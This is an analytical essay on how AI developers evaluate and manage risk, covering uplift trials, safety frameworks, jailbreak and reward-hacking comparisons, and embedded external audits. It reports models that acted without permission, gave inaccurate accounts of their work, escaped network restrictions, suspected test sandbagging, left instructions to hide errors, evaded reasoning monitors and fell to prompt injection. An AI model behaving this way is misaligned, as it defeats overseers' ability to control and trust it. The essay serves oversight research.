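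Simulated users can't replace people in studies of long-term harm. An AI model can imitate a lonely person for 50 messages, but it doesn't become lonelier or lose a skill over several months. Weidinger and colleagues wrote in 2025 that understanding the risks of sustained, personal interaction with AI would require more long-term studies than researchers had published.

Companies have begun to pay more attention to users' wellbeing. One of the system cards that Anthropic publishes with its models has a section on it, with tests for child safety, suicide and self-harm, and eating disorders. Because a single conversation on these serious subjects can go badly wrong, they are easier to test than dependence.

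Anthropic is also offering $5 million in grants for independent research on how AI affects wellbeing. In the accompanying guidance, *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, Anthropic asks researchers to include clinical experts, measure unnecessary refusals as well as harmful answers, and say how simulated users may differ from real ones. It suggests at least 100 distinct scenarios for a complex multi-turn test. Researchers can realistically write and check that many, but 100 results without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 3%.

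### Harms to people outside the conversation

A study of an image generator's users would miss people who never used it but were harmed by its pictures. For example, a user who makes a fake nude picture of a classmate gets what he asked for, but the classmate is harmed. She may not know which company's product made the picture, in which case her complaint won't reach the developer.

A developer can test whether an image generator refuses obvious requests to edit someone's photograph without their consent. Testing for consent itself is harder, because a photograph does not show whether the person in it agreed to the edit, and a user can claim to be that person. The severity of the harm also depends on who sees the picture, which no test of the generator alone can measure.

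Current evaluations also miss harms to the workers who label training data and moderate content. Some spend their days reading or viewing disturbing material so that users don't have to. Reuel and colleagues found that only 8.06% of developers' release reports mentioned this work. Outsiders published almost nothing on it either, because they would need developers to disclose whom they employ, in which countries and for which tasks.

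A researcher who followed every user and every victim separately would still miss some harms. Suppose chatbots from several companies help a million people write better job applications. Each applicant benefits from the help, but if employers can no longer tell careful applicants from careless ones, they may fall back on personal connections, and people without connections lose out. A test of any one chatbot would find nothing wrong, because no application contains an error and the chatbots produce the effect together.

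Researchers could study such effects by comparing towns, schools or industries that adopted AI at different times, as economists do to study new laws. They would need data on who uses which systems and for what, and much of that data belongs to the developers.

### What 153 novices did in a laboratory

The best public example of a study with people is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether language models help beginners with laboratory skills that someone could misuse. Models had already beaten experts on written biology tests. In most earlier public studies, participants planned on paper, and the few studies that involved hands-on work were short or had ten or fewer participants.

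Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them access to leading language models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet alone. Everyone worked without human guidance on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus, three of which formed the core sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know who was in which group, and the researchers had registered the main outcome before the work began.

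The study ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 sessions of four hours each. Participants attended 37 sessions on average, which comes to

153 × 37 × 4 ≈ 22,600 hours

of paid participants' time in a fully equipped laboratory. The results appeared in February 2026. An automated benchmark could have tested the same models in a small fraction of that time.

Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference this small. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, a 2026 essay on AI safety evaluations, Steph Batalis recommends asking what researchers measured in any experiment and which claims the measurement supports. This trial supports a narrower claim than "language models don't help novices".

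The main result is based on nine successes. Hong and colleagues planned the trial expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the language-model group to succeed, but the work turned out to be much harder. If language models had nearly doubled the true success rate, from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the increase. For an 80% chance, the researchers would have needed more than 300 people in each group, roughly four times as many as they had.

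After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to language models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a moderate disadvantage and a large benefit. Under the statistical model's assumptions, the probability of some benefit was 85.5%. This estimate deserves less weight than the planned comparison because the researchers chose the analysis after they knew that few people had succeeded.

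The language-model group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. It succeeded more often on one of the core tasks (68.8% against 55.3%), though that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large average effect from mid-2025 models, but it is compatible with a modest one and cannot rule out a doubling.

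The trial provides weaker evidence about the most dangerous users. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Most participants were students, and 40% of those with language models never uploaded an image for the model to examine. A determined person might learn to use the models better, have more time, or get some expert help. On the other hand, the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks, so real attempts would face obstacles that the trial left out. The models also had no safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous material.

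Newer models need new studies. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which teams, at least one of them made up of experts, wrote reports with help from the company's Claude Mythos 5.2 model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, although no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The exercise suggests that models are becoming more useful to experts, but it can't show how novices would perform in a laboratory. It also relies on graders' estimates of the time saved, whereas Hong and colleagues compared people who did the work.

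The trial also shows that missing evidence can make a system look more dangerous than it is. Anyone relying on the written tests would probably have expected a much larger effect. Even participants with language models rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and their confidence in the models' usefulness fell between the second and eighth weeks, a change that a test lasting one afternoon would have missed.

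### Who is missing from the tests

The trial's participants came from the Boston area, spoke English well and were mostly undergraduates. Such a sample is reasonable for one laboratory study, but similar samples across many evaluations leave no evidence about large groups of users.

A good average can hide the result. Suppose 95% of parents write to the medical chatbot in English and receive a dangerous answer 0.1% of the time, while 5% write in another language and receive one 1% of the time. The overall rate is

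0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 1% = 0.145%,

which looks only slightly worse than the English figure. But the smaller group receives more than a third of all the dangerous answers. If the developer tests 3,000 messages chosen at random, about 150 will be in the second language, and even a clean result on those would leave room for a failure rate of 2%. The developer has to test more messages from small groups than their share of users would suggest.

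Translating an English test isn't enough to catch harms in other regions. According to Anthropic's guidance on wellbeing, slang, coded terms, cultural norms and crisis services differ between regions, so both the risky messages and the right answers may differ. A reply that gives a teenager in Kenya an American crisis line might pass a translated test but would be little help to her.

The gaps don't always lead to worse results. Earlier research had shown that translating a harmful request into a language with little training data could get past a model's safeguards. The EPFL researchers expected the same with agents, but the agents completed harmful tasks at very similar rates in all seven languages tested. This is encouraging evidence about misuse, but it doesn't show whether a chatbot's medical advice is equally accurate in each language.

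Outside evaluators don't reliably fill these gaps. Reuel and colleagues found that these evaluators mostly study American models, followed by Chinese ones, so a model popular only in a smaller country may get little outside testing. They also warn that bias tests with only two gender categories leave out non-binary people, and that averages can hide harm to people who belong to more than one disadvantaged group.

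### Should the gravest harms come first?

Developers can reasonably defend these gaps. Experts and laboratory time are scarce, and a mistake about biological weapons could kill far more people than a mistake in careers advice. Some of the worst harms are also irreversible, while a company can correct a biased answer later.

Artificial Analysis made a similar choice when it launched a safety index in December 2026. The index combines five tests of whether models refuse harmful requests and still answer harmless ones. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains that the first version concentrates on harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, to set a baseline for the industry. That version leaves bias, manipulation and privacy for later, because the right response depends on judgement or context.

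Starting an index with severe harms that most people condemn is sensible, since people who disagree about bias can still agree that a chatbot should not help with a chemical attack. But non-consensual sexual imagery is also left for later, and few harms are more widely condemned, so severity and consensus can't be the only reasons for the order. That harm may be harder to include in a test of refusals.

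The interviews by Reuel and colleagues also suggest that companies don't rank harms by severity alone. One interviewee said companies focus on toxic content because it threatens their reputation, and care less about bias and unequal performance because these threaten it less. A shortage of biologists also doesn't explain why developers stopped publishing figures on energy use.

Risk also depends on how many people a harm affects. With 700 million people using leading AI systems every week, a harm that affects one user in 1,000 reaches 700,000 people. Weapons testing should still come first if the harm makes them slightly worse at arithmetic, but the priority is less obvious if it leaves them dependent on a chatbot and cut off from their families. A developer that has never measured that harm can't claim to have compared it with weapons risks.

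Developers who test the gravest harms first can still say which harms they have not yet tested. Yu and colleagues found that only 72 of the 210 safety benchmarks (34%) include a statement of the risks they do not cover. Adding one requires no laboratory, and it would keep a buyer from taking a high score on weapons and hate speech as evidence that a chatbot is safe for a lonely teenager.

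## How well do developers turn test results into safeguards and release decisions?

A company that knows what its tests cover and how far to trust them still has to decide whether to release the system. The largest AI developers try to settle part of this decision in advance by publishing safety frameworks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from 2023, and in 2026 several OpenAI models reached the highest level of danger it defines.

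### From a threat to a decision

A safety framework starts from a threat model, an account of how a system could lead to severe harm. In an example from Ziosi and colleagues, a gang with moderate resources uses ransomware to extort money from small companies. An AI system helps the gang collect email addresses, write the ransomware and compose convincing messages. Each stage takes less time and skill, so the gang attacks more often and succeeds more often.

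The developer then sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which it considers the threat serious. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two thresholds. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while one with "Critical" capability could open unprecedented new ones. In cybersecurity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches the Critical level if, with little or no human guidance, it can find unknown flaws in secure systems or carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets.

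Next, the company tests each new model to see whether it has crossed a threshold. If the model reaches the High threshold, the framework requires safeguards before release. If it reaches Critical, the framework also requires them during development, since a model that can break into secure systems could do damage before it is released.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the result. The leadership making the final choice is therefore also responsible for the company's revenue.

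This process covers only some risks. OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. In 2025 it listed three: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. It moved persuasion out of the framework and now handles it through usage rules and investigations of misuse. Emotional dependence would probably fail these criteria too, because it develops slowly and is hard to measure. A threshold needs something measurable, but this requirement means that a harm nobody can measure will never trigger a safeguard, however severe.

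### Capability as a substitute for risk

Aviation and nuclear regulators set limits on harm. AI companies mostly set limits on capability and use them as a substitute. An invented example shows what this leaves out. Suppose 100 gangs each attack 20 companies a year and succeed 2% of the time:

100 × 20 × 0.02 = 40 successful attacks.

If 100 gangs each attack 50 companies with help from a new model, and 4% of the attacks succeed, there are 200 successful attacks. The developer might learn something about the 4% by testing the model, but not how many gangs exist or how many of them will use it. If the police arrest half the gangs, successful attacks fall to 100, although the model's test score hasn't changed.

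Ziosi and colleagues find that companies' thresholds mainly capture whether harm is possible and often neglect outside factors. Developers rarely estimate how likely harm is, partly because the worst events have little or no precedent. The review describes one way to do so, which divides an attack into steps, estimates how often each would succeed without AI, uses benchmark scores to estimate how much AI changes those figures, and combines the results. Researchers have applied this method to nine cybersecurity scenarios. Converting benchmark scores into real success rates looks like the weakest part, because many benchmarks predict behaviour in use poorly.

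A capability threshold defines when a company should add safeguards, but not how much risk is acceptable afterwards. OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Two reviewers could agree on all the evidence and still disagree about whether the safeguards meet that standard, with no way to settle the disagreement.

Companies usually judge each danger separately as well, and Ziosi and colleagues find that the rules for combining them are often missing or implicit. Suppose a company accepts a 1% yearly chance of disaster from each of five independent dangers. The chance of at least one disaster is

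1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9% a year,

which the company might have rejected if anyone had calculated it. Many developers also omit the safety margin that the European code of practice calls for. And companies attach different consequences to their thresholds. Meta has used some as tripwires for stopping development or withholding a model, while Anthropic and OpenAI use theirs as a ladder on which each step brings stricter protections. The same test result could halt a project at one company and add a filter at another.

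Established practice also ranks safeguards. ISO/IEC Guide 51 puts inherently safe design first, protective devices second and warnings to users last, because guards can fail and people ignore instructions. An inherently safe language model would never have learned the dangerous knowledge. Ziosi and colleagues report early evidence that filtering the training data can achieve this for complex scientific subjects, but not for simpler tendencies such as toxicity. Determined users can often recover knowledge that developers have tried to erase after training. Developers therefore depend heavily on filters, monitoring and restricted access, which rank lower and have short track records.

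### Would better science be enough?

Ziosi and colleagues divide the unsolved problems in AI risk management into three classes, because each needs a different kind of work. The first class covers problems that lack scientific or technical consensus. For instance, nobody knows how to make a model forget something permanently, and only further research will help. The second covers conflicts between AI practice and established risk management. For example, companies set limits on capability while the standards require limits on harm, so either the companies or the standards bodies would have to change their approach. The third covers failures of implementation, where the principle is fairly clear but organisations apply it badly or not at all. Ziosi and colleagues include in this class the weak oversight of internal deployment, in which a company's own staff use a model before the public does.

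The review lists seven open problems in setting risk criteria, applying them and deciding whether to deploy a model. It classifies four as conflicts with established practice, three as failures of implementation, and none as a lack of scientific consensus. A company could write down how much risk it will accept, or who may approve internal use of a new model, without waiting for a better benchmark.

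The count has limits because Ziosi and colleagues offer their list as illustrative, and the classes reflect their own judgement. Safeguard and release decisions also depend on risk estimates, and the review does find a lack of consensus about those, for example about how to build risk models that include all the important pathways. A company needs both a credible estimate and a clear limit to compare it with, but it can set the limit itself.

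### When nobody can rule out the danger

In 2025, several developers added protections against biological weapons before the danger was certain, and OpenAI later did the same for cybersecurity. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported in December that the company was planning as though its new models could pose a High cybersecurity risk.

Eight months later, on 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in a forthcoming model, Astra. It based this conclusion on expert assessments and tests from the previous few days. Although the finding was preliminary, OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, which included isolated test environments and restricted access to networks and tools.

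By the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, OpenAI had dropped the qualification. Its *Safety overview* states that the model "meets our Critical threshold". With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, and ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it with stronger protections and, as its *Path to Astra* had announced, initially limited the most advanced cyber functions to a group of testers.

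The August decision therefore looks right in hindsight. If OpenAI had waited for a firm finding, it could have spent most of a month developing a Critical model under weaker security. Precaution also makes sense when missing a danger would do much more harm than adding unnecessary safeguards. If it would do 100 times as much harm, adding the safeguards is the better bet whenever the chance of danger exceeds about 1%. A company doesn't need a precise test to make that judgment, and acting before the evidence is complete is ordinary good practice in safety engineering.

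The company's need to guess is less reassuring. If a test can never rule out a danger, every sufficiently capable model will get the same label, and the label will no longer help anyone choose between safeguards. Cybersecurity may be close to this point. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi's commentary on OpenAI's next release, notes that both new models are Critical and seem moderately more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and that OpenAI has no higher level to test for. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI was already rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that it had largely set in 2023.

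There is some doubt about OpenAI's decision to rate both GPT-6.2 models High rather than Critical for biological and chemical capabilities. On OpenAI's own tests for the High level, scores fell slightly compared with GPT-6 Astra, but Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, found large improvements. thezvi suspects that the model recognised OpenAI's tests and held back. That is a guess, and the two sets of tests may have measured different skills.

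Doubt about a safeguard has less predictable consequences than doubt about a capability. Palia, Gully and Brooks (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Evaluation* that evidence can be good enough for one decision and too weak for another. If a model gives someone usable help with a chemical weapon even once, that may justify restricting access, whatever the failure rate. Approving a product for release takes much more, such as tests of the finished product, assumptions about who will use it, and a plan for monitoring it.

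When OpenAI could not rule out a dangerous capability, it tightened security. It could not use the same rule for safeguards, because nobody can rule out that a filter will fail, so the company would never release anything. It has to accept some uncertainty. Palia and colleagues recommend doing so openly, by naming the person who accepted the uncertainty, recording why it was tolerable, and specifying which changes to the product would cancel the approval. They work at Microsoft and draw on professional experience, not on a trial of their proposal, so its effect on decisions is unknown.

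### How well do the safeguards hold?

Precaution achieves little if the required safeguards are easy to defeat. Ziosi and colleagues mention a public competition in 2025 that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven developers, including Anthropic, Meta, and OpenAI. That total shows that failures were common across the industry, but not which safeguards were better.

In July 2026 FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, published a comparison of four leading models. FAR.AI counted "universal jailbreaks", bypasses that worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

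| Model | Universal jailbreaks found |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 |
| Grok 4.5 | 448 |

Two companies had evidently built protections that held up against attacks to which two competitors were vulnerable. The testing conditions were identical, so the set-up is unlikely to explain the difference. This result also weakens the common excuse that no developer could be expected to do better.

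FAR.AI warns that it used readily accessible attacks and that a zero does not prove a model is secure. It made 1,500 attempts on each model. If those had been independent trials, the 3/n rule would still allow a success rate of up to 0.2%, and someone who wants to misuse a model needs only one success. Under the scoring rule, a bypass that worked on 70% of requests would not count, although it could still be very useful to a criminal. FAR.AI also did not measure whether the answers would have helped anyone cause harm.

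Public safety may depend most on the weakest safeguard, because a person whom one chatbot refuses can try another. If four equally capable models are available to everyone and three refuse every dangerous request, a patient attacker will end up using the fourth. The other three make the search longer but don't reduce what the attacker can eventually obtain. Each company's framework covers only its own models, so a developer can follow its framework perfectly without much reducing the danger to the public.

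In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched a tracker that found equally wide gaps, though mostly in other kinds of protection. It measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without really doing the task. According to iAfrica, which relayed a TechCrunch report, GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8% of the time and Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. The tracker also covers prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Attackers compromised Gemini 4 Argon in 2.3% of cases and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL in 94.3%.

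One Google model had the best result on one measure while another did very badly on a different one, so a single safety ranking of companies would hide large differences between models and measures. The reward-hacking figures come from only 25 scenarios, which are enough to distinguish 0.8% from 62.8% but too few to rank the best performers. Gray Swan examined misuse, as FAR.AI had, and found that safeguards against chemical and biological requests weakened under sustained pressure.

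### Which commitments held?

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release the following month. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that in internal tests the model sometimes carried on with a project without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had improved in some areas but "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

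This is strong evidence that test results can stop a release. OpenAI gave up a product despite fierce competition, before any customer had been harmed. The thresholds in its Preparedness Framework concern capability, but these faults concerned propensity, so the safety team looked beyond the framework's main triggers. That is encouraging, but it means the decision depended on the company's judgement at the time. An outsider could not tell whether OpenAI was keeping a commitment without knowing what standard it had set before the tests began.

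OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, less than two months after shelving its predecessor, GPT-6.1, partly because of poor reporting. According to the passages of OpenAI's system card that thezvi quotes, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. The card compares it with GPT-6 Astra, so it may still have been much better than GPT-6.1. OpenAI may also have relaxed its standard, and a published limit on misleading reports would let readers tell whether it had.

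OpenAI also found that the GPT-6.2 models were worse than before at resisting attempts to bypass their safeguards, and it adjusted what they would refuse, although thezvi describes the problem as only partly fixed. The company deserves credit for reporting the decline publicly.

OpenAI's September pause in training was short, but it led to a specific change in how the company trains its models. On 20 September, a research model got around its network restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on OpenAI's later account. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company cut off the models' internet access before it resumed.

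OpenAI has also put tighter controls on its models' most dangerous abilities. In November it released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra for finding and exploiting software flaws, to a small group of vetted customers. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that, without its deployment safety instructions, the model exceeded its limits in 0.07% of graded runs, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor. These are OpenAI's own figures, and independent verification is limited.

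Anthropic, by contrast, dropped a broader pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in February 2026, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A serious argument for this change is that if the most careful company stops and the others continue, the less careful ones will build the most powerful systems. But a promise with this condition gives the least protection when the race is closest, which is when companies are most tempted to cut corners.

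The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* describes a related exception in OpenAI's framework, under which the company may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model. The same article mentions reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of preparedness, said automation had helped the company strike "a good balance".

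In 2026, then, a company remained willing to delay a particular model or stop work for a few days, but an open-ended promise to stop did not last. Short delays cost less, and the company decides when they end. They still prevent harm if the company uses the time to fix the fault, but customers and governments can't plan around them because the company is free not to delay.

In *People must remain in control of the future*, published at the end of November, OpenAI complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. It proposes common rules requiring developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. Such rules would weaken the excuse that a competitor might go first. However, OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts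 text, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity may be a convenient measure of general ability, but it is an even less direct measure of harm than a test of hacking skill. OpenAI would also benefit from rules that bind its competitors, though this doesn't make the proposal wrong.

### What a safety case would add

When developers use capability thresholds, they add safeguards if tests suggest danger. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, who must argue from evidence that a specific system is safe enough for a specific use. Engineers in several other industries already write safety cases.

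For the medical chatbot, the main claim might be that fewer than ten children a month will receive a dangerous dose because of its advice. The company's estimate of five would rest on the three figures from its risk analysis: a million questions a month, one dangerous answer in 20,000, and one parent in ten who doesn't check. Each figure needs its own evidence, and a reviewer can look for the weakest. If the company has only guessed the last one, and the true share is 30%, the estimate becomes

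1,000,000 × 1/20,000 × 3/10 = 15 a month,

and the main claim is false, even if the tests of the chatbot were perfect. A page of benchmark scores would not have exposed this gap.

Developers have started to use safety cases, though at first only for some risks. Ziosi and colleagues cite Anthropic and Google DeepMind as early examples. Some researchers want developers to go further and argue that the probability of a catastrophe will stay below a stated limit for as long as the system is in use. OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published the day after the release of GPT-6.2, that it had introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before each new stage: research, use by employees, and public release. Reviews before internal use would address one of the implementation failures described in the open-problems review. OpenAI says the new requirements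 slow its releases.

Engineers developed safety cases for mature systems whose hazards they understood well. Ziosi and colleagues warn that safety cases are less useful when risks are numerous, poorly defined or hard to model, and that a polished argument can create a false sense of safety because it cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of. A company that wants to release a product also has an incentive to write a persuasive case. These problems justify having a reviewer try to refute the case more than they justify going without a case, because a developer that releases a model without one relies on the same assumptions but hasn't written them down.

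OpenAI's own safeguards show which assumptions such a case would have to defend. The company relies on several layers of protection, which may not fail independently. Suppose a model's training fails to prevent one harmful action in 100 attempts, and a monitor misses one harmful action in 100. If the failures are independent, one attempt in 10,000 gets past both. But if the monitor misses half of the actions that the training fails to prevent, the figure is

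1/100 × 1/2 = 1/200,

which is 50 times as many. This could happen if the same trait that makes a model misbehave also makes it good at hiding what it is doing. In some of OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. thezvi expects such monitoring to lose most of its value where it matters, although he accepts that monitors can still catch some attempts at sabotage or escape when they see the model's actions as well. A safety case that multiplied the two failure rates would need evidence that the layers fail separately.

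Some safeguards are much easier to test than others. IT之家 reports that OpenAI has built a control system that can stop further output from its research models within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Anyone with access could check that by timing it. But the 35 seconds don't include the time people take to decide to give the order. In the September incident, according to Mint, monitoring alerted the company after 15 minutes, and the training run continued for about two and a half hours after that. If most of that delay came from people working out what had happened and what to do, a faster shutdown system would have saved very little time.

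## Can outsiders check what developers report?

OpenAI supplied most of what the public knows about the September incident and the shutdown system. Its account may be accurate, but an AI developer usually chooses the test, runs it, interprets the result and profits from a release, so it has the opportunity and a reason to be lenient at every step.

A lenient developer doesn't have to lie. Suppose the medical chatbot gives a dangerous answer 1% of the time. A test of 300 questions then has about a 5% chance of coming out clean. If the developer runs ten independent versions of the test, fixing what looks like a fault in the questions after each bad result, the chance that at least one comes out clean is

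1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

The developer might sincerely believe that version is the best one and publish it. Someone who received every question and answer from the clean run would find nothing wrong with it, because the problem is in the other nine runs.

### What each degree of access can verify

Suppose the developer reports that the chatbot gives a dangerous dose in one answer in 20,000, and that this rate is within the limit it set in advance. How much an outsider can check depends on what the developer lets them see.

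| Access | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|
| Published documents | Whether the developer stated its limit, methods and results |
| The public chatbot | How often the released version gives a dangerous dose |
| The model before release, with its filters on and off | Whether the model itself avoids dangerous answers or depends on a filter |
| Saved versions from training, training data and test records | Whether the model had seen the test questions, and how many earlier tests it failed |
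| Staff, internal messages and incident logs | Whether managers set the limit before they saw the estimate |

Published documents mainly help readers notice gaps. The *OpenAI Transparency Report*, by Stanford CRFM, a research centre that rates developers' openness, gives OpenAI zero on disclosure of how it acquires training data. OpenAI had named broad sources, such as the public internet and business partners. Readers can see that this answer is incomplete but can't fill in the missing details.

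Outsiders can test a model's capabilities better when they have access before release. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has given outside testers early checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during development. For GPT-5, they examined deception, hacking, the planning of laboratory work and the ability to work alone on long tasks.

Testing only the last checkpoint before release still misses many problems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend as much on a company's monitoring and procedures as on the model.

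Training records can reveal how a behaviour began. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI found that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol started leaving instructions for future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. An outsider who questioned only the finished model might notice that it hid errors, but would be unlikely to learn when this behaviour began or whether training had rewarded it.

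To check claims about a company's own conduct, evaluators need access to its employees and internal records. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed a risk report by Anthropic in 2025, it received existing internal documents and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees. Employees can also raise problems that an outsider would not think to ask about.

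Evaluators also need time. After the Hugging Face breach, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated OpenAI. They had six days on site in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

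### OpenAI's four embedded assessments

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI laboratories. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same and give the evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations for a first phase.

Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says they will look for subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the measures that keep it or its successors aligned and under control. They will investigate whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it occurs when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether anyone reading a model's reasoning would detect it. UA.News reports that OpenAI will provide relevant code and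 data, along with records of training runs that include the rewards the model received, and will let the team question intermediate checkpoints. The access covers only agreed claims, models and periods.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks from early December examining the alignment tests that OpenAI runs on its models after training. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the lab will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI's staff use, along with the models' unedited reasoning, many transcripts of earlier runs and documents from OpenAI's safety cases. Transluce can ask for more, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. The two organisations also plan a longer assessment in early 2027. According to the OpenAI announcement that thezvi quotes, this assessment would cover how test results inform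 release decisions.

METR will study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model receives rewards for successful behaviour. It will look for misaligned behaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed, and it can choose its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledges that this study is narrower than the survey of misalignment METR had proposed. METR may also assess OpenAI's monitoring, but that depends on an agreement about the assessment's scope.

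Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. It will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. thezvi compares this to contract work and mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work may well make the models safer, but it is a weaker independent check than the other three because Goodfire will later be judging training runs it helped repair.

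### Who decides what the public learns?

The assessors will write their own reports, but OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information. OpenAI may not ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable, but it may remove the evidence behind that finding. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Transluce has a similar right, and will also report which access requests OpenAI approved or declined.

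The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's full report, but Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even if those results are the most worrying. This restriction matters because the model that reached a public chatbot in September was also a research model.

Another rule lets Apollo publish what it hears from employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer says that a monitor was switched off for a weekend. If Apollo has the monitor's logs and they confirm this, it can publish the information. If it doesn't have the logs, it must ask OpenAI to confirm the statement. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and faulty memories, but a reader who learns only that OpenAI declined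 to attest to something can't tell whether it was false or just embarrassing.

OpenAI also selects the employees whom Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest candidates. Suppose five of 100 engineers know about a problem. If an assessor interviewed ten engineers chosen at random, the chance of meeting at least one of the five would be about 42%. If the company chooses the ten, it can reduce that chance to zero, even unintentionally. With open access, the five could also come forward. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, its terms require it to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This might discourage an engineer with bad news about a manager from speaking up.

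### Is this the access Altman promised?

Transluce writes that its access in its own pilot is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. This statement is better evidence than most outside criticism because Transluce negotiated the terms and has chosen to work under them.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees at all. Tomek Korbak, OpenAI's former technical contact for outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face breach, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Korbak has first-hand knowledge of how OpenAI treats evaluators, but he also has a dispute with the company, which had recently fired him and two other safety researchers. According to thezvi,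 OpenAI said it dismissed the three for sharing information inappropriately during outside safety work, which could make the remaining staff more cautious with assessors. Mother Jones, which also criticised the terms, discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright violations.

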